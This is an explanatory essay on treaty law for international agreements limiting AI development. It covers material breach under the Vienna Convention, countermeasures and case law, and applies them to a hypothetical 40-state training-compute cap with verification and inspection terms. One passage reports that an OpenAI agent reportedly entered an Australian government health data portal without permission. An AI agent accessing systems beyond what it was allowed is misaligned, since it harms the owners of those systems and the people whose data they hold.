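# Breach and Termination of International AI Agreements

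## Treaties, pledges and limits on AI training

The law on breach and termination of international agreements determines which violations release other states from their own duties, who may declare that a violation has occurred, and when an agreement ends for all parties. States developed these rules for agreements on borders, trade and weapons. Some politicians and researchers now want agreements that would limit the development of artificial intelligence. The rules would have to work for these agreements too, although a violation could be hard to prove and, once somebody has built a dangerous system, impossible to undo.

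Suppose several countries agree not to train AI models beyond a certain size, and one comes to believe that another has done so anyway. The first country must decide whether it is still bound by the agreement. If it exceeds the limit itself and its suspicion turns out to be wrong, it is the violator. If it waits for certainty, it may hold back for a year while a rival pulls ahead. The remaining countries have to work out whether there have been two violations, one, or none.

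### Treaties and pledges

The consequences of breaching or ending an international AI agreement depend first on what kind of agreement it is. A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates duties under international law. Even a document titled "memorandum" or "joint statement" can be a treaty if the governments meant to take on legal duties. They usually show this intent through their wording ("shall" rather than "intends to") and by ratifying the text, which means formally consenting to it after getting whatever approval their own law requires.

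A political pledge is a promise that governments make to one another without meaning to create a legal duty. Breaking one can cost a government trust or trade, and governments do keep many of them. But a state that stops keeping a pledge has not acted unlawfully by that alone, and the others need no legal ground to stop as well. The magazine War on the Rocks gives the example of the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for exchanging military information: in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia simply announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces. (A pledge can still contain elaborate rules about violations, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did.)

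The main set of rules for treaties is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, began work on it in 1949. States adopted the text in 1969, it took effect in 1980, and by May 2026 it had 119 parties, including China. The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it. It treats much of the convention as customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they must. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore come under largely the same rules as any other. But custom has no official text, so the United States could accept the substance of an article and dispute its details.

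### Four ways an agreement can stop applying

Termination ends a treaty for all its parties. In December 1994, the members of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade decided to terminate it. They had just created the World Trade Organization to replace it, and the old agreement ended a year after the new organization opened.

Withdrawal is one party's exit from a treaty, which may remain in force for the others. When the United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in November 2020, the agreement remained in force for the other parties. The United States rejoined a few months later.

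The remaining two both happened to New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. In February 2023 Russia announced a suspension, meaning that it would temporarily stop performing parts of the treaty without leaving it. The treaty lapsed in February 2026 because its term ran out, so ending it required no new decision.

Withdrawal from a two-party treaty terminates it, since a treaty needs at least two parties. Withdrawal and termination can be very different in a treaty with 40 parties, though perhaps less so if two of them matter far more than the rest.

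### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The most prominent arrangements on AI are between the United States and China, and they are all pledges.

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, where they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The White House said the dialogue's task was "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). There is no single signed text. Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares them. The American version refers to an "SI Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "by" November 2026, while the Chinese version refers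 to an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange "in" November. The difference is trivial in practice, but treaty negotiators spend weeks removing such differences because the outcome of a later dispute may depend on them.

The channel is also unfinished. The White House gave no start date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. Australia has said that an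 OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in this way. If an American agent did the same in China and Washington did not report it, Beijing could complain but could not identify a rule that Washington had broken.

War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, and notes that they include no verification or enforcement. They also don't slow anyone's AI development. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

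Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These commitments differ, because a drone that picks out and strikes a single truck by itself would break the first but probably not the second.

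No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so none can settle which one the presidents meant. The Chinese account was even looser. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". An unwritten promise can legally bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance that its foreign minister had given to a Danish diplomat in conversation. But nothing in Bessent's or Xinhua's account suggests that either president meant to take on a legal duty.

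Trump also announced on November 20 that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The only treaty in the field is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024. By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but China had not. Only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member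 states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. It therefore cannot have been in force in December 2026, even if several more governments ratified quickly.

Until then, signatories have a weaker duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, calls this "expressive hard law", a phrase borrowed from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, meaning that the treaty is binding in form but for now serves mostly as a signal.

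Even in force, the convention would do little about dangerous training runs. Its aim is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3 excludes national defense and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could itself interfere with rights or democracy. The research exclusion covers most of what happens in a data center during training.

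The convention does not define breach. Parties report on what they have done, and a Conference of the Parties, where all of them meet, may make recommendations and help with the "friendly settlement" of disputes. The conference cannot rule that a party has violated the convention. The closest thing to a penalty is Article 23, which lets the conference restrict a state's participation in its work if that state has lost its Council of Europe membership over a serious violation of the Council's statute, a separate treaty. Under Article 29, parties must try to settle disputes through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. Article 35 lets a party denounce (withdraw from) the convention at any time without giving a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect three to four months later.

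### Training compute and why proposals cap it

None of these arrangements limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement between the United States and China "may be near impossible" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). Limits on AI development exist only in proposals, including some full draft treaties, and many of these proposals set those limits by training compute.

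Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. A language model contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the computers feed it text in small pieces (tokens), measure how badly it predicts the next piece, and adjust the parameters to do slightly better. A common rule of thumb for the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is there because each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations.

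A cap on the number of operations used in training is attractive in practice because that number can be predicted fairly well before training starts. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is until it exists, and by then the harm may be done. Large training runs also require a lot of physical equipment. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take 10,000 chips about 29 days and draw more than ten megawatts of power. An installation that size is much easier to find than a piece of software, but hiding one is still possible, and fewer chips are needed for the same work as newer models come out.

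A cap is weak because operations are only a proxy for capability. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of compute, so a fixed cap allows stronger models every year. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, and negotiators would have to decide whether that work counts toward the total.

For others to check that a party is keeping to a cap, the party would have to declare where its large data centers are, who owns them, how many AI chips of each type they hold, and which big training runs have taken place there. Inspectors could then count chips, compare electricity use with the declared work, and look at training records. They might also repeat a small part of a run from saved copies of the model and check that the result matches. These declarations and inspections would expose information that companies and armies would rather keep private.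 They would also create many ways for a party to fail to comply without training a forbidden model, such as filing a form late, miscounting chips, or keeping an inspector waiting at the gate.

### The example agreement

Since no such treaty is in force, an invented one has to serve for testing the rules. The example agreement has these terms:

- 40 states are parties.
- No party may conduct or allow a training run above 10^25 operations.
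- Each party registers its large data centers.
- Each party declares its chips and its large training runs once a year.
- Inspectors may check the declarations on site.

The example's cap on training, 10^25 operations, has a loose precedent in the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that poses "systemic risk", and it imposes extra duties on the developer rather than prohibiting the training.

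State A holds 50% of the regulated chips, state B holds 30%, and the other 38 states hold the remaining 20%, or about half a percent each if they share it evenly. A and B each accept the cap mainly because the other does. Most of the 38 could not do much damage alone, although half a percent of a very large stock of chips may still be enough for one forbidden training run.

Counting states and counting chips can then lead to opposite conclusions about how much of the agreement is left. If 21 of the smaller states withdrew, most of the parties would have left, but about 89% of the chips would still be under the cap. If only B withdrew, 39 of the 40 parties would remain, but A would have lost its main reason for staying.

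The five terms include no rule on what counts as a serious violation, who decides, or how a party may leave. General treaty law fills such gaps. Its central rule on violations is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which can entitle other parties to suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach."

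## What counts as a material breach in general treaty law

A breach does not by itself end a treaty, and even after a material breach the other parties may decide to carry on as before. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines which violations count as material, which parties may respond, and what each of them may do.

The International Law Commission, which drafted the article, explains in its 1966 commentary, in the United Nations records of the treaty conference, that some lawyers wanted a broad right to abandon a broken treaty because the world has no effective way to make states keep their promises. Others feared that a government would allege "a trivial or even fictitious breach" to escape a treaty it had come to find embarrassing. Earlier practice gave little guidance, because governments that had denounced treaties over a violation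 had often decided to leave for other reasons and had little interest in discussing the law.

### Repudiation and essential provisions

Article 60 defines two kinds of material breach. The first is a repudiation that the convention does not permit. A government does this when it rejects the whole treaty without a lawful ground for leaving, for example by announcing that it will no longer follow any of it. *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018) cites a broad definition of repudiation from the international lawyers Bruno Simma and Christian Tams, which covers every means by which a party intends to relieve itself of its obligations.

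Even a repudiation leaves the treaty in force until the other parties respond. Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer whose proposal was the main basis for the article, thought this obvious but worth writing down. His 1963 report, in a United Nations yearbook, cites the 18th-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who saw that treaties would be "empty formalities" if a state could cancel its duties just by rejecting them.

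The other kind of material breach occurs when a state violates a provision that is "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. Applying this test requires working out what the treaty is for, which is often hard. Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, counts seven uses of the phrase "object and purpose" in the convention and finds that only Article 60 has "or" instead of "and". Specialists still disagree on whether "object" and "purpose" are two things or one. If they are two, the "or" makes a material breach somewhat easier to establish, because a provision need only be essential to one of them.

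A provision can be essential without being central to the treaty. Waldock's predecessor, Gerald Fitzmaurice, had proposed a test of "fundamental breach", meaning a breach that went to the root of the relationship between the parties. Waldock thought this test was rather strict, and the commission agreed to use the word "material" instead. Waldock gave the example of a clause that sends disputes to arbitration. Such a clause is a side matter in most treaties, but a government may have signed only because the clause was included.

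Inspection rules play a similar role in an arms treaty. A state that gives up a weapon on the understanding that it can inspect its rivals loses something important when they refuse to admit inspectors, even if they are hiding nothing.

Some governments found the definition too vague from the start, a criticism that has held up well. A record kept by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal organization of Asian and African states, shows that Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) objected in 1967 that it would often be difficult to tell whether a breach was material.

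### Who may respond, and how

In a two-party treaty, the injured state may invoke a material breach as a ground for terminating the treaty or for suspending all or part of it. The drafters chose the words "invoke as a ground" to make clear that the injured state cannot terminate or suspend the treaty just by declaring a breach. If the other state denies the violation, or denies that it was material, the two must try to resolve the dispute peacefully.

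Responding to a breach is harder when a treaty has more parties, because a response aimed at the violator can hurt states that have done nothing wrong. Article 60 gives the most power to the other parties when they act unanimously. They may then suspend or terminate the treaty, either between themselves and the violator or for everyone. In the example agreement, all 39 other states would have to agree, so a single state friendly to the violator could block the response.

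A party "specially" affected by the violation may act alone, but only to suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Suppose ten countries open their airports to one another's airlines, and then one of them bars the planes of one other. The excluded country may close its airports to the violator's planes, but it must keep them open to the other eight countries' planes.

That remedy does not work for disarmament, since a country cannot rearm against only one other party. According to the commission's commentary, an innocent state that resumes making the weapon to match the violator breaks its promise to all the others, but if it holds back, it may be unable to protect itself. Article 60 therefore has a further rule for treaties in which a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". Any party except the violator may then suspend the treaty between itself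 and all the others without first getting their agreement.

Duties of this type are interdependent obligations, which each party performs only because all the others do. A cap on training compute is almost certainly one, because a state that exceeds the cap does so toward every party at once, unlike a state that stops sharing data with one particular country.

These rules do not let a single state terminate a treaty that has three or more parties. Waldock's 1963 draft would have allowed any innocent party to terminate the treaty between itself and the violator, and to withdraw from the treaty if the violation had frustrated its purpose for everyone. In 1966 the commission voted 12 to 1 to delete the right to withdraw, reasoning that the remaining parties also have interests and that suspension normally protects the injured state well enough.

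The article also has an exception that Switzerland proposed at the Vienna conference. Parties may not respond to a material breach by suspending or terminating provisions that protect "the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character. The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims are the standard example. If one army abuses its prisoners, the opposing government may not start abusing the prisoners it holds, who had no part in the violation.

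The scope of this exception is uncertain, as Chatinakrob discusses. One could argue that it covers a limit on dangerous AI because such a limit protects human beings. But disarmament treaties ultimately protect human beings too, and the commission used disarmament as its leading example of a treaty that an innocent party must be free to suspend.

### Does a trivial violation count?

The biggest dispute about Article 60 is whether small violations of important provisions count as material breaches. For example, an inspection clause may well be essential to an arms treaty, but it is unclear whether the host country has committed a material breach if a guard keeps the inspectors waiting for 20 minutes.

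On a literal reading, even a short delay in granting access is a material breach if an essential provision of the treaty required immediate access. Article 60 defines a material breach as the violation of an essential provision. The word "essential" describes the provision, and nothing in the definition specifies how serious the violation must be. When a treaty defines a term, that definition controls, whatever the term suggests in ordinary speech, so any violation of an essential provision is material, however small.

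The drafting history gives this reading some support. Waldock's version required a breach "so substantial as to be tantamount to setting aside" a provision, but the drafters had removed those words by 1966, probably because they no longer wanted the requirement.

Still, the commission's 1966 commentary weighs against the literal reading. The members agreed unanimously that the right to suspend or terminate should exist only where the breach is "of a serious character". They may have thought the word "essential" ensured this. The literal reading also defeats one of the article's main aims, since it provides the kind of pretext that worried the second group of lawyers. Nearly every party to a complicated treaty will at some point have violated an essential provision in a minor way, and any other party that wanted to leave could use that violation as grounds for doing so.

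The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers whose summaries of the law carry weight in US courts, took this view in its 1987 Restatement of US foreign relations law. Under the Restatement, a breach is material only if the violation of the essential provision is itself significant. The law professor Frederic Kirgis argued similarly in a 1989 article.

Later writers disagree about how Simma and Tams replied in their 2011 commentary. Chatinakrob cites them for the view that a violation must at least be "substantial", while others cite the same commentary against the Restatement. Simma and Tams also argue that a response under Article 60 must be proportionate to the breach. This suggests a way to accept the literal definition without its worst results. A 20-minute delay would count as a material breach but would justify only a very small response, perhaps a similar delay at the other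 side's gate.

That position depends on whether a proportionality limit applies to Article 60. The article does not mention one, and the legal scholar Mohammed Gomaa has argued that its rules already contain all the proportionality that states must observe. If Gomaa is right, the literal reading is quite dangerous, because a trivial violation could release another party from the whole treaty. Unlike those who follow Kirgis, those who read the definition literally therefore need a separate argument for limiting responses.

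### What courts did with the rule

In the four best-known cases, a state or international body claimed that another state's violations justified ending an agreement or not performing it, and the claim succeeded in one of them.

A claim of material breach succeeded in the Namibia case. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern neighboring South West Africa, now Namibia, for the benefit of its people. South Africa later rejected United Nations supervision of the mandate and extended apartheid, its system of racial segregation, to the territory. In 1966, the UN General Assembly declared the mandate terminated.

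The Security Council then asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence. The court advised in 1971 that the termination was valid and the presence illegal. It treated the mandate as a kind of treaty and found "a deliberate and persistent violation of obligations" that destroyed the object and purpose of the relationship. The Vienna Convention was not yet in force, but the court considered Article 60 in many respects a statement of existing customary law. This is one reason the rule matters for countries that never ratified the convention, such as the United States.

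Fitzmaurice, by then a judge on the court, dissented. In his view, a state that disputes whether an obligation exists has not necessarily repudiated it. The distinction could matter for an AI agreement, because a government that says a certain kind of computation doesn't count as training is disputing the scope of the cap, and it may be sincere.

The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case of 1997 was about dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build them together, but Hungary stopped work on its share in 1989, citing environmental dangers. Czechoslovakia started on a substitute, known as Variant C, which would divert the river on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty, arguing in part that Variant C was a material breach.

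The ICJ held that this termination had no legal effect. Czechoslovakia violated the treaty only when it diverted the water in October 1992, not when it built Variant C, so Hungary had acted five months too early. The court added that Hungary had prejudiced its own right to terminate by abandoning the joint works first. By the end both states had broken the treaty, but it remained in force. The judges thought that letting two parties' violations together dissolve a treaty would set a disturbing precedent.

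Macedonia v. Greece, before the same court, arose from Greece's objection to its neighbor calling itself Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In an interim accord of 1995, Greece promised not to block the country from joining international organizations as long as it used the name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia" there. Greece nonetheless objected to Macedonia's admission to NATO in 2008. When Macedonia sued, Greece replied that Macedonia had violated the accord first. The headnotes to the International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011) list three defenses that Greece based on this allegation, one of which was that its objection was a response to a material breach.

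The court rejected all three. It found only one violation by Macedonia, an army unit's use of a symbol that the accord prohibited. That use had ended in 2004 after Greece complained. The court did not regard this as a material breach, and Greece had not shown that its objection in 2008 was a response to the violation.

Judge Simma was blunter in *Separate opinion of Judge Simma* (2011). He doubted that anyone responsible in Athens had thought of the objection as a legal response to a breach when they made it. He saw it as a "politically motivated attempt" to make Macedonia give way on the name, and thought Greece's lawyers had found legal reasons for it afterward.

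The most recent of the four arose from a 2009 agreement between Croatia and Slovenia to let an arbitral tribunal decide their border. In July 2015, newspapers published recordings of telephone calls in which the arbitrator appointed by Slovenia discussed the tribunal's confidential deliberations with Slovenia's representative in the case. Both resigned. Croatia declared a material breach and said it was ending the agreement.

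The tribunal, with new members, accepted that Slovenia had violated the agreement. But it held in 2016, and repeated in its 2017 final award, that Croatia could not terminate the agreement on that ground, because its purpose was to settle the border and a tribunal with replacement arbitrators could still do that. Croatia has never accepted the result.

These decisions only partly show how to treat trivial violations. The Namibia violations were so grave that they would have counted as material under any test, and Hungary lost mainly because of timing and its own conduct. In the Greek case, the court did not explain whether the rule about symbols was inessential or the violation was too minor. The Croatian case is the best evidence for Kirgis and the Restatement. A duty not to collude with an arbitrator is surely essential to a fair arbitration, and Slovenia's violation was not trivial. The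 tribunal still considered how the violation had affected the agreement's purpose, and found that the damage was repairable.

An arbitral award binds only the parties to it, and a future court could read the article more literally. But a government that left a treaty over a minor violation would take a considerable legal risk.

### Countermeasures

A state injured by a violation that falls short of a material breach can still respond. Tams (2016) divides the law on treaty breaches into three bodies of rules: the general law of treaties, the law of state responsibility, and the clauses of particular treaties. The law of state responsibility covers countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as withholding a payment due under a treaty, but that a state may use to make a violator stop.

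Suspending a treaty differs legally from taking a countermeasure, though the two can look the same from outside. A state that lawfully suspends a treaty no longer owes the suspended duty, while a state taking a countermeasure still owes it but is excused from performing it as long as the other side's violation lasts. The International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility, reproduced by ILSA, describes countermeasures as essentially temporary and justified only until they achieve their aim. They are available against any violation of international law, material or not. They must also be proportionate, which under the commission's 2001 articles means "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the violation and the rights at stake.

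The Air Services arbitration of 1978 shows how loosely a tribunal may apply this. The American airline Pan Am wanted to fly passengers from the US West Coast to Paris, moving them to a smaller plane in London. France said its air treaty with the United States did not allow the switch. When a Pan Am plane landed in Paris anyway, French police surrounded it and did not let the passengers off. The US authorities then ordered Air France to stop flying between Los Angeles and Paris, but before the order took effect, the two governments agreed to arbitrate.

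The tribunal decided that the treaty did allow the change of planes, and that the American order was a lawful countermeasure. It found that the order was not clearly disproportionate, even though stopping a rival's entire Los Angeles service may seem a lot in return for a dispute about the size of a plane. The tribunal thought that proportionality could only be judged approximately, and that it had to weigh the principle at stake as well as the money the airlines might lose.

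Czechoslovakia failed the same test in the Danube case. It argued that Hungary's refusal to build its share of the dams justified diverting the river. The ICJ disagreed because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

Greece wanted an easier option than either remedy, so it relied on an old principle of contract law, the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, under which a party may withhold performance while the other side does the same. Greece argued that a state could use this principle against a minor breach without first notifying anyone or proving anything.

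The court did not decide whether international law still contains such a principle, since Greece had not met even its own conditions for using it. Simma thought the court should have held that it does not. In his view, Article 60 fully sets out when treaty law lets a state stop performing because of another's breach, and lesser violations justify only countermeasures. He had argued the opposite in 1970 and said he had changed his mind. He worried that the principle would be open to abuse because a state often cannot take the other side to court. Another judge in the case, Emmanuel Roucounas, thought the principle survives.

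Simma's answer seems safer for arms control and AI. If the old principle applied, a government could secretly stop reporting its training runs and, once discovered, justify this as a response to a rival's late paperwork.

In an agreement such as a compute cap, however, countermeasures are seriously limited because they may target only the state that committed the violation. If state B exceeds the cap, state A could respond by withholding machinery that it owes B under a trade treaty. But if A trains an equally large model, it also breaks its promise to the other 38 parties, and B's violation does not excuse that. To exceed the cap lawfully, A would need the right to suspend the agreement, which Article 60 gives when obligations are interdependent.

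### How termination can free the violator

Under Article 70 of the convention, terminating a treaty frees all its parties, including the violator, from any further duty to perform it. The violator may then lawfully do what the treaty prohibited, though it remains responsible for what it did while the treaty was in force and may still owe compensation.

Setear opens *Responses to Breach of a Treaty and Rationalist IR Theory* with a hypothetical case. A dozen nations promise not to build breeder reactors, which produce material usable in nuclear weapons. Satellite pictures then reveal that one of them has started building one. Setear asks, among other things, whether one of the remaining 11 may now build its own. If so, the region may end up with two breeder reactors, and releasing the second nation from its promise will have done nothing to close the first.

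Whether termination punishes or rewards a violator depends mostly on what the violator wanted. A state that hoped to cheat secretly while the other parties complied loses its advantage when the treaty ends. The prospect of that loss may deter it from cheating, which is the best argument for having the remedy. But a state that wanted to leave the treaty gets what it wanted, and may get it sooner than by withdrawing if withdrawal required a year's notice.

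Expulsion has the same weakness. The other parties can unanimously terminate a treaty between themselves and the violator, which would leave the expelled state with no cap. In a trade agreement, expulsion can still be a heavy penalty because the expelled state loses access to markets. But members of an agreement that only limits AI training gain little except one another's restraint, and a state outside it would still get most of that benefit without limiting its own training.

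Suspension by a single party does less damage. If B violates the cap and A suspends it between the two of them, A and B no longer owe it to each other. B still owes it to the other 38 parties and violates that obligation again with each further forbidden run.

### A late declaration and a run at ten times the cap

Suppose one of the smaller parties to the example agreement submits its annual declaration three weeks late because the responsible ministry was short of staff. Nobody suspects the party of hiding anything.

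The duty to declare chips and training runs is probably essential, since inspectors can do little without knowing what they should find. On the literal reading, the late form is therefore a material breach. Because the cap is an interdependent obligation, each of the other 39 parties could then claim a right to suspend it. Unless a proportionality limit applied, State A could lawfully train a model of any size because another party filed a form late.

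If the violation itself must be significant, the late declaration is ordinary non-compliance. The other parties can complain, or withhold some information from that state until it submits its form. The decisions in the Greek and Croatian cases support this answer, since the lapse was isolated, has ended, and did not prevent the agreement from working. But if B refused for a year to declare a new data center that other countries could see from space, the other parties would be unable to check the second-largest holder of chips. That refusal could be a material breach even if no forbidden training had taken place.

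Now suppose that B conducts a training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the cap. This is a material breach on every reading, because the cap is the main point of the agreement and B has exceeded it by a wide margin. Each of the other parties may suspend the agreement with respect to itself, but ending it for everyone would need the consent of all 39.

The Danube case limits how early they may act. Building a data center that could perform such a run does not violate the cap, just as building Variant C did not violate the 1977 treaty. The violation begins when the run passes 10^25 operations. With 100,000 chips of the type described earlier, B would pass that point on about the third day of a 29-day run. That would leave more than three weeks to respond before the model is complete, but A would have to know about the run and would normally have to notify the other parties and wait three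 months before suspending anything. The convention allows a shorter wait in cases of "special urgency".

Suspension also has a condition that fits AI badly. Under Article 72, parties must not do anything during a suspension that tends to obstruct the treaty's resumption. A might want to use the suspension to train a model as large as B's. It could stop training when the cap returned, but it would still have the model.

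## Breach thresholds that treaties write for themselves

Governments can write their own breach rules into a treaty because Article 60(4) preserves any treaty provision that applies in the event of a breach. They can set a threshold higher or lower than material breach, or one that releases the parties even when nobody has violated anything.

Existing treaties set their own breach thresholds in four main ways. They name the provisions that matter most, measure a quantity or its effects, let parties match what a rival builds, or use a broad term and leave a political body to apply it. Negotiators should also specify whether their rule replaces Article 60 or adds to it. Otherwise, a party that cannot show that a breach meets the treaty's own threshold may try to invoke Article 60 instead.

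### Naming the provisions that matter

Since the early 1990s the European Union has put "essential elements" clauses into its agreements with other countries. These clauses usually name respect for human rights and democratic principles, and let one side suspend some or all of the agreement if the other violates them. The EU has used them mostly against African, Caribbean and Pacific states, often after a coup, and has usually withheld aid while keeping the agreement, as it did with Fiji after the army took power there in December 2006.

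The post-Brexit agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has a more elaborate version. Article 771 in the Council of the European Union's *Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (2021) lists three essential elements: upholding democracy, the rule of law and human rights; respecting the Paris Agreement on climate change; and countering the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The rules on trade and fishing, which take up most of the agreement, are not on the list. A party that breaks those rules may face arbitration and lose some trade benefits, but does not trigger this clause.

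Under Article 772, a party may suspend or terminate all or part of the agreement if it considers that the other has committed a "serious and substantial failure" to fulfil an essential element. The failure must also be "of an exceptional sort that threatens peace and security or that has international repercussions". Before acting, the party must request an immediate meeting of the Partnership Council, a joint body of the two sides, and give the Council 30 days to find a solution. The party's response must be proportionate and should disturb the agreement as little as possible.

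These terms settle the two main disputes about Article 60, since the failure must be serious and the response proportionate.

It is easy to decide whether a provision is on the list, but harder to agree on whether a failure is "serious and substantial". Serious acts by large economies almost always have some repercussions abroad. For climate change, the negotiators tried to remove the doubt by adding that an act which "materially defeats" the object and purpose of the Paris Agreement always counts as a serious and substantial failure. The parties could still disagree about whether an act meets that test. If the United Kingdom left the Paris Agreement, it could argue that the agreement itself permits withdrawal. The EU could reply that the United Kingdom had separately promised to respect it. The EU would probably have the stronger case, but it would not be certain to win.

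A government can stay below this kind of threshold by moving slowly. It might lower the retirement age for judges one year and narrow the courts' powers the next, so that no single step looks exceptional.

Under Article 779, either party can also end the EU-UK agreement without alleging any failure, by giving about a year's notice. In practice, the essential-elements clause therefore offers a faster way out and the option of suspending only part of the agreement.

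The same agreement sets a much simpler threshold for missed payments. If the United Kingdom does not pay its contribution to an EU research program, the EU can suspend British participation 45 days after giving notice. Once the United Kingdom reports that it meets the conditions again, the EU has 30 days to assess whether it does. If the suspension lasts a year, the EU must either propose new conditions or end British participation. Neither side has to prove that the failure was grave, because a missed payment is easy to verify and the penalty is limited to the program.

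### Measuring quantities and effects

Some thresholds are numerical. The United Kingdom may leave one of those EU programs if the program's budget grows by more than 15% over the original plan and certain other conditions hold. An accountant could decide most such cases. But a numerical threshold always lets a party stop just short of it. The EU could raise the budget by 14% without giving the United Kingdom this way out.

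The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, combines numerical limits with a test of effects. It capped tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each bloc could have up to 20,000 tanks, for example, according to the security nonprofit NTI.

The negotiators also worried about weapons that the limits did not cover. Article XIX allows a party to withdraw if another party increases its holdings of such weapons "in such proportions as to pose an obvious threat to the balance of forces", even if the increase does not violate the treaty (FCDO 1993).

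They had good reason to worry. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply. It then argued that three army divisions fell outside the limits because it had reassigned them to coastal defense. Western governments delayed ratification until Moscow agreed in 1991 to count the divisions' weapons toward the limits.

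A test of effects has the advantage of measuring what a neighboring country fears, but Article XIX gives no number for an "obvious threat". If a state added 3,000 tanks not covered by the treaty, a neighbor with 400 tanks might find the threat obvious, while an ally with 5,000 might not. A state could also add a few hundred each year, leaving no clear moment to object.

The negotiators did set a number for one loophole. A country could have tried to hide infantry fighting vehicles from the count by giving them to its internal security forces, so under Article XII, any such vehicles beyond the first 1,000 count toward the country's limits. This threshold is much easier to apply than "obvious threat", but it also lets every government keep up to 1,000 of these vehicles out of the count.

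Probably no government would need to rely on the balance-of-forces test, because the preceding paragraph of Article XIX contains a supreme-interests clause. That clause lets a party leave when it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its most important interests at risk. A government alarmed by its neighbor's tanks could cite them as the extraordinary event and avoid arguing about what counts as obvious. The test may have been more useful as a warning, since all the parties could see from it in advance which kind of lawful build-up could justify another party's withdrawal.

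### Letting parties match a rival

The naval treaties of the 1930s contained escalator clauses, which let a party answer a rival's ships with more or bigger ships of its own while staying in the treaty.

Part III of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the United States, Britain and Japan could each have. France and Italy did not join that part. Article 21 let a party exceed its limits if it thought that new construction by a power outside Part III had "materially affected" its national security. That party chose the size of its increase and had to tell the others the amount and the reasons. The others could then make a "proportionate increase".

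American officials disagreed even about what counted as proportionate, such as whether the United States could respond to another country's extra light cruisers with heavy cruisers, which carried bigger guns.

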